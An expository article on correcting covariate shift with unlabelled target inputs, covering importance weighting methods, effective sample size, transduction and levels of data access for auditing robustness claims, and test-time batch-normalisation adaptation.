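# Using unlabelled test inputs to correct covariate shift, and how auditors check what was used

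## Covariate shift and the ways a system can see test inputs

A machine-learning classifier learns to assign labels to inputs from examples that people have already labelled. Its developers usually measure how often it is wrong on further examples of the same kind, and the figure is a fair forecast as long as later inputs resemble those examples. Often they do not: a hospital buys a new scanner, or a company takes a model that it built for one social network and runs it on another. Covariate shift is the case in which the inputs change in this way while the correct labelling of any given input stays as it was. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.)

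Developers can broadly respond to covariate shift either by adjusting the model to the new inputs, without using labels, or by building a model that has to cope without seeing those inputs first. Both approaches can lead to the same reported accuracy, but that accuracy has different implications for the system's users.

### Source, target and risk

The source is the distribution behind the labelled training data. The target is the distribution on which people use or test the system. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $h$ for the classifier. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, define the expected error, or risk, of a classifier as its average loss over a distribution. On the target this is

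$$R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big],$$

and $R_S(h)$ is the same average over the source. If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the long-run error rate.

Any distribution over inputs and labels splits into two factors, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$: how often each input turns up, and how likely each label is once the input is known. Under covariate shift only the first factor moves:

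$$p_S(x) \neq p_T(x), \qquad p_S(y\mid x) = p_T(y\mid x).$$

Kimura and Hino trace the assumption to Hidetoshi Shimodaira, whose 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, dealt with situations such as sample surveys, where the observed inputs are distributed differently from those in the whole population. The label need not be a fixed function of the input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats it as a random draw given $x$, which allows for noisy labels and hidden causes.

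For a fixed classifier, then, the chance of a mistake on any particular input is the same in source and target, and the risk changes only because the mix of inputs changes. Consider a classifier that meets two types of input, A and B, say daytime and night-time photographs. It errs on 5% of type A and on 20% of type B. The source is 80% type A and the target is 80% type B, so

$$R_S = 0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 8\%,$$
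$$R_T = 0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 17\%.$$

The error rate has more than doubled, although the classifier and the labelling rule have not changed. Anyone who can count the type B inputs in the target can calculate the 17% error rate without any target labels, which is one reason unlabelled inputs are useful. Getting the error below 17% is harder because it requires a different classifier.

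This arithmetic assumes that the mix of inputs within each type stays the same. Covariate shift keeps the chance of a mistake constant for each individual input, but a type is a coarse group of inputs. If the target's night-time photographs were darker than the source's, the 20% would no longer hold, even if every label rule stayed the same. Corrections that use features computed by another model need similar caution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* allows $x$ to be either a raw input or such a learned representation, but $p(y\mid x)$ can be stable for the raw input and unstable for a representation that discards information.

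### Label shift and changes in the labelling rule

Covariate shift is only one way that source and target can differ. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates it with posts on two platforms. The same post probably expresses the same sentiment on either platform, but the platforms attract different posts. Under label shift, the label proportions change, $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, $p_S(x\mid y) = p_T(x\mid y)$. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives a clinical example, in which patients with a given diagnosis behave alike in both populations.

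The two assumptions sound similar but have different consequences. Suppose that 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones show a certain symptom. A patient with the symptom has a 50% chance of being ill if one patient in ten is ill, and a 90% chance if half are. So $p(y\mid x)$ changes with the proportion of ill patients, and a correction that assumes it is fixed will be wrong.

The labelling rule can also change, which is known as concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* gives the example of sorting articles into local and world news, where the right answer depends on the newspaper's city. Reweighting, which counts a source example more heavily when inputs like it are more common in the target, does not correct for this. In Kimura and Hino's derivation, the weights turn the source's $p(x)$ into the target's, but the last step also requires the source's $p(y\mid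 x)$ to equal the target's. If the rule for type B has changed in the target, so that the classifier now errs on half of those inputs, its true target error is 41%. The reweighted source data still give an estimate of 17%, because the source labels follow the old rule.

The target inputs would not reveal the difference, since they look the same in either case. Tasche (2023) points out that many joint distributions of inputs and labels fit the observed target inputs perfectly, so the inputs alone cannot distinguish them. The analyst has to add an assumption, typically using causal reasoning to choose between covariate shift and label shift. If the label is a disease and the inputs are symptoms it causes, for instance, label shift is the more natural guess. A developer who corrects for covariate shift is therefore assuming that $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged, which unlabelled target inputs cannot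 confirm. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that methods for covariate shift often leave possible changes in $p(y\mid x)$ unexamined. Ruling out such changes requires at least some target labels or solid outside knowledge.

### Induction and transduction

Under this assumption, how a method can use target inputs depends on when it receives them. An inductive method fixes its model before it sees any test inputs, which here means the inputs used to compute the reported score. A transductive method takes the training data and the set of test inputs together, and its prediction for one test input can depend on the others. Mohri's lecture slides, *Transduction*, also describe semi-supervised learning, in which the learner receives an unlabelled sample in addition to the labelled one but must then predict for all points, most of them unseen.

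*PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) credits Vladimir Vapnik with the first explicit account of transduction. His argument starts from the principle that "one should not solve a more difficult problem as an intermediate step", as Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006) word it in *Semi-Supervised Learning*. For example, a clinic that wants diagnoses for 500 particular patients does not need a rule that covers every possible patient.

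The mathematics behind this is a matter of counting. A family of classifiers usually has infinitely many members, but on a finite list of inputs most of them agree. Take rules of the form "answer yes above this threshold" on a line: there are infinitely many thresholds, yet on 100 distinct points they produce only 101 different sets of answers. An inductive error bound has to average over the points that might turn up, or allow for the worst of them, whereas someone who holds the actual points can count the distinct sets of answers directly. In Vapnik's chapter of the same volume, with $\ell$ training inputs, $\ell$ test inputs and $N$ distinct sets of answers, every classifier in the family satisfies

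$$\text{test error} \;\leq\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\eta)}{\ell}}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$. *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (2011) likewise reports that bounds derived directly for transduction come out tighter.

The probability in Vapnik's bound is over random splits of one pool of inputs into a training half and a test half. Under covariate shift, the training and test inputs do not come from such a split, so the theorem does not apply. Vapnik mentions shift only informally. He writes that transduction improved performance significantly in work he published with Sterin in 1977, which used one clinic's data to classify another clinic's patients. He also concedes that this kind of adaptation is not easy to formalise.

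Transduction does not reliably beat induction on ordinary data either. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013) describes transduction as inference "from particular to particular" and reports an experiment with 800 handwritten digits for training and 100 for testing, all of them twos or sevens. The paper's transductive algorithm made 5 errors and left one digit undecided, while a standard support vector machine, which is inductive, made 1 error. This is weak evidence against transduction in general, because the algorithm took its test inputs one at a time and aimed more at trustworthy confidence values than at accuracy. But Chapelle and colleagues also found no systematic advantage for transduction in their book's benchmark. They consider two explanations for the gains that do occur. Transduction may solve an easier problem, or it may benefit from unlabelled data in the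 way semi-supervised learning does. They see ample evidence for the effect of unlabelled data, but know of none that specifically supports the easier-problem explanation.

If they are right, a separate sample from the target should often help as much as the test inputs. The exception is a test set with structure that a separate sample would lack. Vapnik's example is the zip code on an envelope. One person wrote all the digits, so a system that reads them together can adjust to the handwriting. A separate pile of other people's envelopes would not help it do that.

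An algorithm's name doesn't reliably show which of these has happened. *Semi-Supervised Learning* ends with an invented conversation in which three researchers fail to agree whether the "transductive support vector machine" is transductive, since it learns from unlabelled inputs but yields a rule for every input. One of them proposes a usable test, which is whether the solution depends on the test points. By that test, the same software is transductive when a developer gives it the scored inputs and inductive when the developer gives it other inputs from the target, so the record needs to show which data were used.

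### Four levels of access

The access level of a result is what the developer's method saw of the target before the score came out.

1. Nothing. A developer trains a sentiment classifier on posts from one platform and ships it to another without having looked at a single post from there.
2. Separate unlabelled inputs from the target. In a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Schuurmans and colleagues divide each of several datasets at random into a tenth for training, seven tenths as unlabelled inputs and two tenths for testing. (Their data involve no shift, but a level 2 result needs the same separation of unlabelled and test inputs within the target.)
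3. The scored test inputs themselves, without labels. The zip-code reader belongs here, because it has every digit on the envelope before it commits to an answer for any of them. So does test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps updating on unlabelled inputs as they arrive for prediction.
4. Test labels or test scores. Schuurmans and colleagues include a comparison method that picks its settings by examining the test data. They call it an oracle and use it as a yardstick.

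A result's level is the highest level reached at any step of its development. For example, a result is level 4 if the developer chose among ten finished models by their test scores, even without training on target data.

Suppose that four developers, one at each level, all report 12% error on the target of the running example, where the original classifier had 17%. At level 1, the classifier is fixed and its developer needed no target data, so the 12% is at least some evidence of how it might do on other targets that nobody has sampled. At level 2, the classifier is also fixed and can classify inputs one at a time, but its developer needed a sample from this target to reach 12%. A customer whose inputs differ may have to collect another sample.

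A level 3 score measures a procedure that takes in a batch of inputs and returns a batch of answers. It is a fair forecast for a system that will again see its inputs in bulk before answering, as when a hospital processes the night's scans every morning, provided that the next batch resembles the tested one. If an emergency department sends one scan and wants the result within a minute, the system has no batch from which to learn that type B has become common, and its error may be back near 17%. The developer could also legitimately adapt the model once, save it and sell it frozen. But the 12% error was measured on the same inputs the model adapted to, so its error on later inputs needs a fresh measurement.

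At level 4, the 12% may not match the error rate in any future use. If 20 versions of a classifier each have a true error of 17% and are all scored on the same 400 target inputs, chance alone spreads their measured error rates with a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. If the versions made their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 would show an error of about 13.5% on average. Versions of one model share many of their mistakes, so the best score is usually closer to 17% than that, but the apparent improvement will still disappear on the next 400 inputs.

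### Who makes, relies on and checks a robustness claim

A robustness claim is a statement that a system maintains some level of performance on a target. The developers who make these claims include companies selling products and research groups publishing benchmark results. Buyers and regulators rely on the claims directly, while patients or loan applicants who will never see the figure rely on them indirectly. An auditor, who may work for the developer, the customer or an outside evaluator, checks the claims.

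The developer knows, or could find out, which target data went into each stage of development. The buyer has only an error rate, and a rate of 12% could come from any level of access. A claim therefore needs a data-access statement that records which target data the developer used, when, and for what. The auditor has to check this statement as well as the error rate. More access generally makes it easier to report a low error rate, so developers tend to benefit from leaving the level vague.

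## Reweighting the training data to match the test inputs

The reweighting mentioned earlier is usually called importance weighting. If an input is four times as common in the target as in the source, its source examples count four times. The developer needs a sample of unlabelled target inputs to calculate these weights, so the result is normally level 2, or level 3 if the sample consists of the test inputs themselves.

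### The weighting identity

The multiplier for an input $x$ is its importance weight, or density ratio, $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. It turns an average over the source into an average over the target. The derivation starts from the target risk and makes one change per line:

$$R_T(h) = \int \ell(h(x),y)\,p_T(x)\,p_T(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy$$
$$= \int \ell(h(x),y)\,p_T(x)\,p_S(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy$$
$$= \int \ell(h(x),y)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,p_S(x)\,p_S(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy$$
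$$= \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_S}\big[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

The second line replaces the target's labelling rule with the source's, which is valid only if the two are the same. The third line multiplies and divides by $p_S(x)$, which must therefore be above zero for every input that can occur in the target. The last line is an average over the source, where the developer has labels.

In the running example, the source is 80% type A and the target is 20% type A, so an example of type A has weight $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. An example of type B has weight $0.8/0.2 = 4$. Weighting the source errors gives

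$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 4 \times 20\% = 1\% + 16\% = 17\%,$$

which is the target error. Unlike the earlier count of types, the identity still holds if the mix within a type changes, because each input can have its own weight. If the target's night-time photographs are darker, the darkest source photographs get more weight than the rest.

Shimodaira's 2000 paper used the identity for training. Instead of minimising the ordinary average loss on the source examples, the developer minimises the weighted one, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$. This makes the most obvious difference when the model is too simple to fit everything. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of fitting a linear model to data from a more complicated curve. The model has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights influence where.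 (A model that can represent the true labelling rule may not need weights at all, which is the subject of theorems in a later section.)

Weighting has a cost, because the answer now depends heavily on a minority of the examples. Out of 1,000 source examples in the running example, the 200 of type B carry 80% of the total weight. The effective sample size measures this concentration:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(800 \times 0.25 + 200 \times 4)^2}{800 \times 0.25^2 + 200 \times 4^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{3{,}250} \approx 308.$$

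So the 1,000 source examples are roughly as informative as 308 labelled examples from the target. The approximation is decent here. The weighted estimate of 17% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with the 2.1 points that 308 labelled target examples would give and the 1.2 points from 1,000.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

The developer doesn't know the source and target densities, so the weights have to be estimated. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) points out that estimating each density separately and then dividing magnifies errors. If the true source density at some input is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, the weight doubles. A common alternative is to estimate the ratio directly, by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.

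1. Pool the source inputs and the unlabelled target inputs, and mark each with its origin. The task labels play no part in this.
2. Train a classifier, often logistic regression, to estimate the probability $q(x)$ that a pooled input came from the target.
3. Turn the odds into weights, $w(x) = \frac{n}{m} \cdot \frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}$, where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of source and target inputs. Suppose that the pool has 1,000 source inputs and 500 target inputs. Type A then has 800 from the source and 100 from the target, so its odds are 1 to 8 and its weight is $2 \times 0.125 = 0.25$. Type B has 200 and 400, so its odds are 2 to 1 and its weight is 4.
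4. Check the weights before using them. They should average about 1 over the source, and the weighted source should have roughly the same feature averages as the target. The effective sample size should be large enough for the job. It is also worth looking at the few heaviest examples, which may be mislabelled or otherwise odd.
5. Retrain the original model on the source examples with the weighted loss.
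6. Choose between settings with importance-weighted cross-validation, explained below.

The classifier in step 2 must estimate probabilities accurately, not just sort inputs correctly. An estimate of 0.99 gives odds of 99, while 0.98 gives odds of 49, so a difference of one percentage point roughly halves the weight. If the classifier separates the two samples perfectly, that signals a problem: either it has memorised its training inputs, which a test on fresh inputs would reveal, or the source and target don't overlap.

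Ordinary cross-validation repeatedly trains the model on part of the source and measures its error on the rest. Under covariate shift it estimates the wrong risk. The weighted version, which Kimura and Hino credit to Sugiyama and colleagues, multiplies each validation loss by the example's weight. In its leave-one-out form, with $h_{-j}$ for the model trained without example $j$, the estimate is

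$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)\,\ell\big(h_{-j}(x_j),y_j\big).$$

Since $h_{-j}$ is trained without example $j$, the identity applies to each term. With the true weights, the result is an unbiased estimate of the target risk of a model trained on $n-1$ examples, which is nearly the model the developer will use.

Weighting can change which model a developer selects. Suppose that a second classifier errs on 10% of both types. Its source error is 10% against the original's 8%, so ordinary cross-validation selects the original. Weighting raises the original's estimated error to 17% and leaves the second classifier's at 10%. The developer then correctly selects the second classifier without any target labels, and therefore without oracle selection. However, Kimura and Hino cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which various weighted estimates consistently underestimated the expected error.

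### Kernel mean matching and direct ratio fitting

Other methods skip the source-versus-target classifier and fit the weights themselves.

Kernel mean matching looks for weights that give the weighted source the same averages as the target. Matching the average of each feature is not enough, because very different distributions can have the same mean. The method therefore maps each input to a vector $\Phi(x)$ in a very high-dimensional space, where an average captures far more about the distribution, and uses a kernel function to compute the inner products it needs there. With source inputs $x_i$ and target inputs $x'_j$, it minimises

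$$\Big\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\Phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Phi(x'_j) \Big\|^2.$$

The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) chooses a function $\hat w$ that makes $\hat w(x)\,p_S(x)$ as close as possible to $p_T(x)$. It measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Only one term of the divergence depends on $\hat w$, so KLIEP minimises the divergence by maximising the average of $\log \hat w$ over the target inputs, while keeping the average of $\hat w$ over the source inputs at 1. Without that constraint, scaling up every weight would increase the objective indefinitely.

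Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) minimises the squared difference between $\hat w$ and the true ratio. This sounds circular, since the true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square solves the problem:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w - w)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[\hat w^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_T\big[\hat w\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The weighting identity turns the middle term, $\mathbb{E}_S[\hat w\,w]$, into an average over the target, so the developer can estimate both terms from unlabelled inputs. In the running example, with weight $a$ for type A and $b$ for type B, LSIF minimises $\frac{1}{2}(0.8a^2 + 0.2b^2) - (0.2a + 0.8b)$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $a = 0.25$ and $b = 4$ again. Kato and colleagues use an unconstrained variant because it only requires solving one set of linear equations.

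All of these methods get worse when the source and target are far apart. Kimura and Hino describe a partial remedy called telescoping, which builds a series of datasets between the source and target, estimates the ratio for each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the results. A ratio of 10,000 might become four ratios of 10, each much easier to estimate. But better estimates do not change how unequal the true weights are, so the effective sample size can still be tiny.

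### When a few examples carry most of the weight

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, connect the effective sample size to error bounds. They express it as a share of $n$. In a large sample this share approaches $s = 1/\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)^2]$, which is 0.31 in the running example. They adapt a theorem by Cortes and colleagues about how far the true target risk can exceed the weighted source error $\hat R_w(h)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the family satisfies

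$$R_T(h) - \hat R_w(h) \;\leq\; \frac{2^{5/4}}{\sqrt{s}} \left[\frac{k\log\frac{2en}{k} + \log\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}\right]^{3/8},$$

where $k$ measures how complex the family is. The theorem assumes that the weights are exactly right. A share of 0.31 makes the bound 1.8 times as loose as it would be without any shift, and a share of 0.01 makes it ten times as loose.

The share tends to shrink sharply as inputs gain features. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature never increases it. In their example, the features are independent and normally distributed, and the target shifts each feature's mean by $c$ standard deviations. The share with $d$ features is then $e^{-dc^2}$. For a shift of half a standard deviation, that is 78% with one feature, 8% with ten and 0.03% with 32. With 32 features, a million examples would be equivalent to about 335. In a simulation, they trained decision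 trees on samples of a million examples, using the exact weights. Only one feature affected the label, but the trees became less accurate as irrelevant features were added.

They propose selecting features before computing the weights. They tested this on ten real datasets, padded with random noise to at least 32 features, and split each dataset so that the effective share fell below 1%. They estimated the weights with logistic regression from the source and 80% of the target inputs, and measured error on the remaining 20%. Trees with selected features and estimated weights did better than trees with all the features, often even when the trees with all the features had the true weights. This suggests that the small effective sample size did more damage than errors in the weights. But the experiment's design favoured feature selection. The noise features helped decide which examples went into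 the source, and the experiment kept only the simulations in which training on the source did worst compared with training on the target. Selection is also risky, because if the developer drops a feature that affects the label, $p(y\mid x)$ may no longer be the same in source and target for the features that remain.

Another option is to keep all the features and make the weights less extreme. Kimura and Hino compare two formulas, each with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

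$$w_{\text{flat}}(x) = \left(\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\right)^{\lambda}, \qquad w_{\text{rel}}(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{(1-\lambda)\,p_S(x) + \lambda\,p_T(x)}.$$

Flattened weights equal the full weights at $\lambda = 1$ and have no effect at $\lambda = 0$, while the reverse is true of relative weights. Relative weights never exceed $1/\lambda$, however rare an input is in the source.

Both formulas add some bias but reduce variance. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the flattened weights in the running example are 0.5 and 2, and the relative weights are 0.4 and 1.6. Either way, an example of type B counts four times as much as one of type A, instead of 16 times. With 1,000 labelled examples, this raises the effective sample size from 308 to 640 and lowers the standard error of the estimated target error from 2.3 to 1.5 points. But after dividing by the total weight, the estimate is now 12.5% on average when the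 truth is 17%, so the full weights are more accurate overall. With only 20 labelled examples, the softened weights are more accurate, with a typical error of 11 points compared with 16 for the full weights. The two are equally accurate at around 150 examples.

This arithmetic concerns estimating an error rate, but similar reasoning applies to training. The developer can try several values of $\lambda$ and compare the resulting models by weighted cross-validation. Validation should still use the full weights, because softened weights estimate the risk on a mixture of the training and test distributions instead of on the test distribution alone.

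### Missing support and unbounded ratios

Weighting cannot help with inputs that the source never contains. Suppose that 10% of the target is infrared photographs (type C), which are absent from the source, and the remaining 90% has the old mix of A and B. Types A and B contribute 15.3 percentage points to the target error, and type C could contribute anything from 0 to 10, so the target error is between 15.3% and 25.3%.

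Accurate weights would average 0.9 over the source here instead of 1, which would be a sign of the problem. However, many implementations divide by the total weight, which brings the average back to 1 and the estimate back to 17%, so the developer should check the average before normalising. The developer should also check inputs that the source-versus-target classifier assigns to the target with near certainty, because they may have no counterpart in the source.

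A subtler problem arises when the source covers the whole target but covers part of it very thinly. If both distributions are normal with the same spread and means one standard deviation apart, they overlap everywhere, yet the ratio grows without limit towards one side. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, observe that much of the existing theory assumes either a bounded ratio or one that is known exactly. They propose a procedure for the case where neither holds:

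1. Estimate the relative ratio $r(x)$, which cannot exceed $1/\lambda$ and is therefore easier to fit.
2. Truncate the estimate just below that limit.
3. Convert it back into an ordinary weight with $w = (1-\lambda)\,r/(1-\lambda r)$.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a relative ratio of 1.6 converts back to a weight of 4. Near the limit of 2, a small change in the ratio greatly changes the weight. A ratio of 1.90 gives a weight of 19 and one of 1.95 gives 39, which is why truncation is necessary. A larger sample of unlabelled inputs raises the cap, allowing larger weights.

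Liu and colleagues prove that a regression model trained with these weights can learn at close to the best possible rate, but the procedure may need far more unlabelled inputs than labelled examples. For the least smooth ratios in their theory, a guarantee covering all the labelling functions they consider requires the number of unlabelled inputs to grow with the square of the number of labelled examples. If the constants in that relationship were one, 1,000 labelled examples would require a million unlabelled inputs from the source and another million from the target. The constants are unspecified and the paper contains no experiments, so these figures are not suitable for planning. Still, the growth rate suggests that a few hundred target inputs may not be enough when the ratio has a long tail.

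### Errors in the estimated weights

Estimated weights are wrong to some degree even when the ratio is well behaved, and the errors pass into the trained model. Kato and colleagues reduce this effect by adding a second source of information, a flexible model $\hat f(x)$ that predicts the average label for each input. To train the model of interest, $g$, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w(x_i)\Big[\big(y_i - g(x_i)\big)^2 - \big(\hat f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2\Big] + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat f(x'_j) - g(x'_j)\big)^2.$$

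The sum on the right uses the predictions of $\hat f$ as labels for the target inputs. The sum on the left uses the real source labels to correct errors in those predictions. If $\hat f$ is right, the correction does not affect the choice of $g$ on average, even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are right, the two terms containing $\hat f$ cancel and leave the ordinary weighted risk. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it needs only one of $\hat f$ and the weights to be right. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, which is usually much smaller than either. To keep overfitting from affecting the result, the method fits $\hat f$ and $\hat w$ on one half of the data, applies them to the other half, and then swaps the halves.

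They tested the method in simulations with 1,000 source examples and 500 target inputs. When the true relationship was quadratic and $g$ was a straight-line model, the mean squared error was 7.3 without weights, 3.8 with ordinary estimated weights and 3.1 with the doubly robust method. Random noise in the labels put the lowest achievable error at about 1. When $g$ had the correct quadratic form, the order reversed, with errors of 1.01, 1.02 and 1.08. They attribute the small loss of accuracy to splitting the data. In another simulation with yes-or-no labels, the three methods performed almost equally with the wrong model, at 0.194, 0.195 and 0.189.

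A flexible regression with no weights scored 1.03 in the quadratic simulation, far better than any version of the straight-line model. Kato and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that much of their method's advantage comes from the flexible model inside it. The method is meant for developers who have to deliver a simple model, and someone free to use a flexible one might be better off doing that.

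### Why the effect fades in deep networks

Deep neural networks are extremely flexible and can often classify every training example correctly. When they can, there are no unavoidable mistakes for reweighting to shift from high-weight examples to low-weight ones.

Byrd and Lipton tested what weights do in this situation. They trained an image network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and weighted one class more heavily than the other by factors of up to 256. They trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, with nine random starting points for each weighting, and measured the fraction of images the network labelled as dogs. The weights had a large effect early in training, but by the end they had no clear relationship to the predictions. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Agreement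 was no higher among networks with the same weighting but different random starts, at 78%, although the 82% figure benefits from a majority vote over the nine starts.

The result held for other image classes, for training data with 5% of the labels flipped, and for BERT, a pretrained language model, when it was trained further to recognise paraphrases. In BERT, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to fade. Developers typically stop after three or four, so weights may well affect a language model trained in the usual way. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, also preserved part of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

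Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading mathematically. Let $m$ be an example's margin, the amount by which the model's score favours the correct answer. With a loss of $e^{-m}$, an example with weight $w$ contributes

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}.$$

So a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters always lowers the loss further, and the margins grow without limit. A fixed reduction of 5.5 then matters less and less. Eventually, the positions of the examples closest to the boundary determine where it lies, whatever their weights.

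For linear classifiers, Xu and colleagues show that the remaining distance from this final boundary is at most proportional to $1/\log t$ after $t$ training steps, and that the weights affect only the constant. This bound shrinks so slowly that halving it requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. A developer who stops training early may therefore see a real effect from the weights, but its size depends on when they stopped. If no linear boundary can separate the classes, the weights matter however long training runs, so weighted logistic regression on overlapping classes still works as intended. The same reasoning explains the results for L2 regularisation, which stops the parameters from growing indefinitely. The strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to the shift.

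Byrd and Lipton assigned weights by class, as for label shift, whereas covariate shift requires weights that depend on the input. The theory by Xu and colleagues allows any set of bounded positive weights, so there is good reason to expect the same fading. Direct evidence is thinner. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale and found that the effect of class weights disappeared after about 230 epochs. Vo then tried covariate shift by merging cats and dogs into "animal" and cars and trucks into "vehicle", and changing the mix within each group between training and testing. Every method scored about 50.3%, including a network trained without any shift. Since a coin toss would do about as well, the experiment says nothing about weighting. (Animals and vehicles should be easier to tell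 apart than cats and dogs, so there was probably a fault in the setup.)

A developer can instead change which examples the network is trained on. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class did change the final predictions, and that weighting the loss did not undo this change. In the running example, a developer could keep all 200 examples of type B and only 50 of type A, which matches the target's mix but discards three quarters of the labelled data.

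### Estimating a target score without target labels

A developer can also use the weights to estimate a finished classifier's unmeasured score on the target data by applying them to its errors on held-out source examples. The 17% in the running example is such an estimate.

The fading effect doesn't matter here, because the classifier no longer changes and the weights are only used to average its errors. But those errors must be measured on examples outside the training set, because a network that classifies all its training examples correctly has a weighted training error of zero under any weights.

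Mistakes in the weights matter more when the weights are used to estimate the target error. Bad training weights produce a worse classifier, which an ordinary test on labelled target data would reveal, but there is no such test when the weights produce the score itself. Suppose the developer estimates the weights as 0.5 and 3 instead of the correct 0.25 and 4. The wrong weights still average 1 over the source data, so they pass the simplest check, but they lower the estimated target error from 17% to 14%.

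*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) studies how many samples this kind of estimate needs. It analyses a version of the classifier method that uses logistic regression and discards source examples whose estimated ratio exceeds a cap. This version provably works if the source and target distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal distributions, and are not too far apart. However, the number of samples in the guarantee grows with the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 256. This makes the guarantee of little help in deciding how much data to collect.

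The standard guarantee for kernel mean matching is less demanding. If the ratio never exceeds $B$ and $M$ measures the complexity of the quantity to be averaged, about $(MB/\varepsilon)^2$ labelled source examples and $(M/\varepsilon)^2$ target inputs give an error of at most $\varepsilon$. But Adil and Błasiok show that a developer can achieve the same rates without weights by training a model on the source to predict the quantity and averaging its predictions over the target inputs. They note that kernel mean matching often performs better in practice, which the standard analysis does not explain.

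A developer who can obtain even a modest number of target labels can more simply estimate the error directly from those labelled examples. In the running example, about 275 of them would give as precise an estimate as the 1,000 weighted source examples, and the estimate would hold even if the labelling rule had changed or the source had missed part of the target.

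## Updating the model on the test inputs themselves

Reweighting requires the labelled source data and a new round of training. The people who run a model often lack the data because its developer kept it private, or can't afford to retrain. Test-time adaptation needs only the finished model and the unlabelled inputs that arrive for prediction. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) surveys more than 400 papers and reports that the large majority of methods address covariate shift. The results are normally level 3.

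### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

An image network turns each picture into many numerical features, known as channels. Many networks rescale each channel after each layer, a step called batch normalisation. If a channel has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a raw value $z$ becomes

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. A finished network normally uses fixed values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the source data, and these can be badly wrong for the target.

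Suppose four source images have the values 8, 8, 12 and 12 in some channel. The mean $\mu$ is 10 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 2, so with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ the normalised values are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Later layers use the sign to tell two classes apart. A new camera then halves every value, giving 4, 4, 6 and 6. Normalising these with the source statistics gives −3, −3, −2 and −2, so the network puts all four images in the first class. Batch-normalisation adaptation replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with the mean and standard deviation of the test batch, which are 5 and 1. This restores −1, −1, +1 and +1 without labels or changes to the learned parameters.

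The correction can still recover a lot under real shifts, which are messier than a halving. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 at five levels of severity. At the highest severity, the new statistics alone lowered the network's error from 40.8% to 17.3%.

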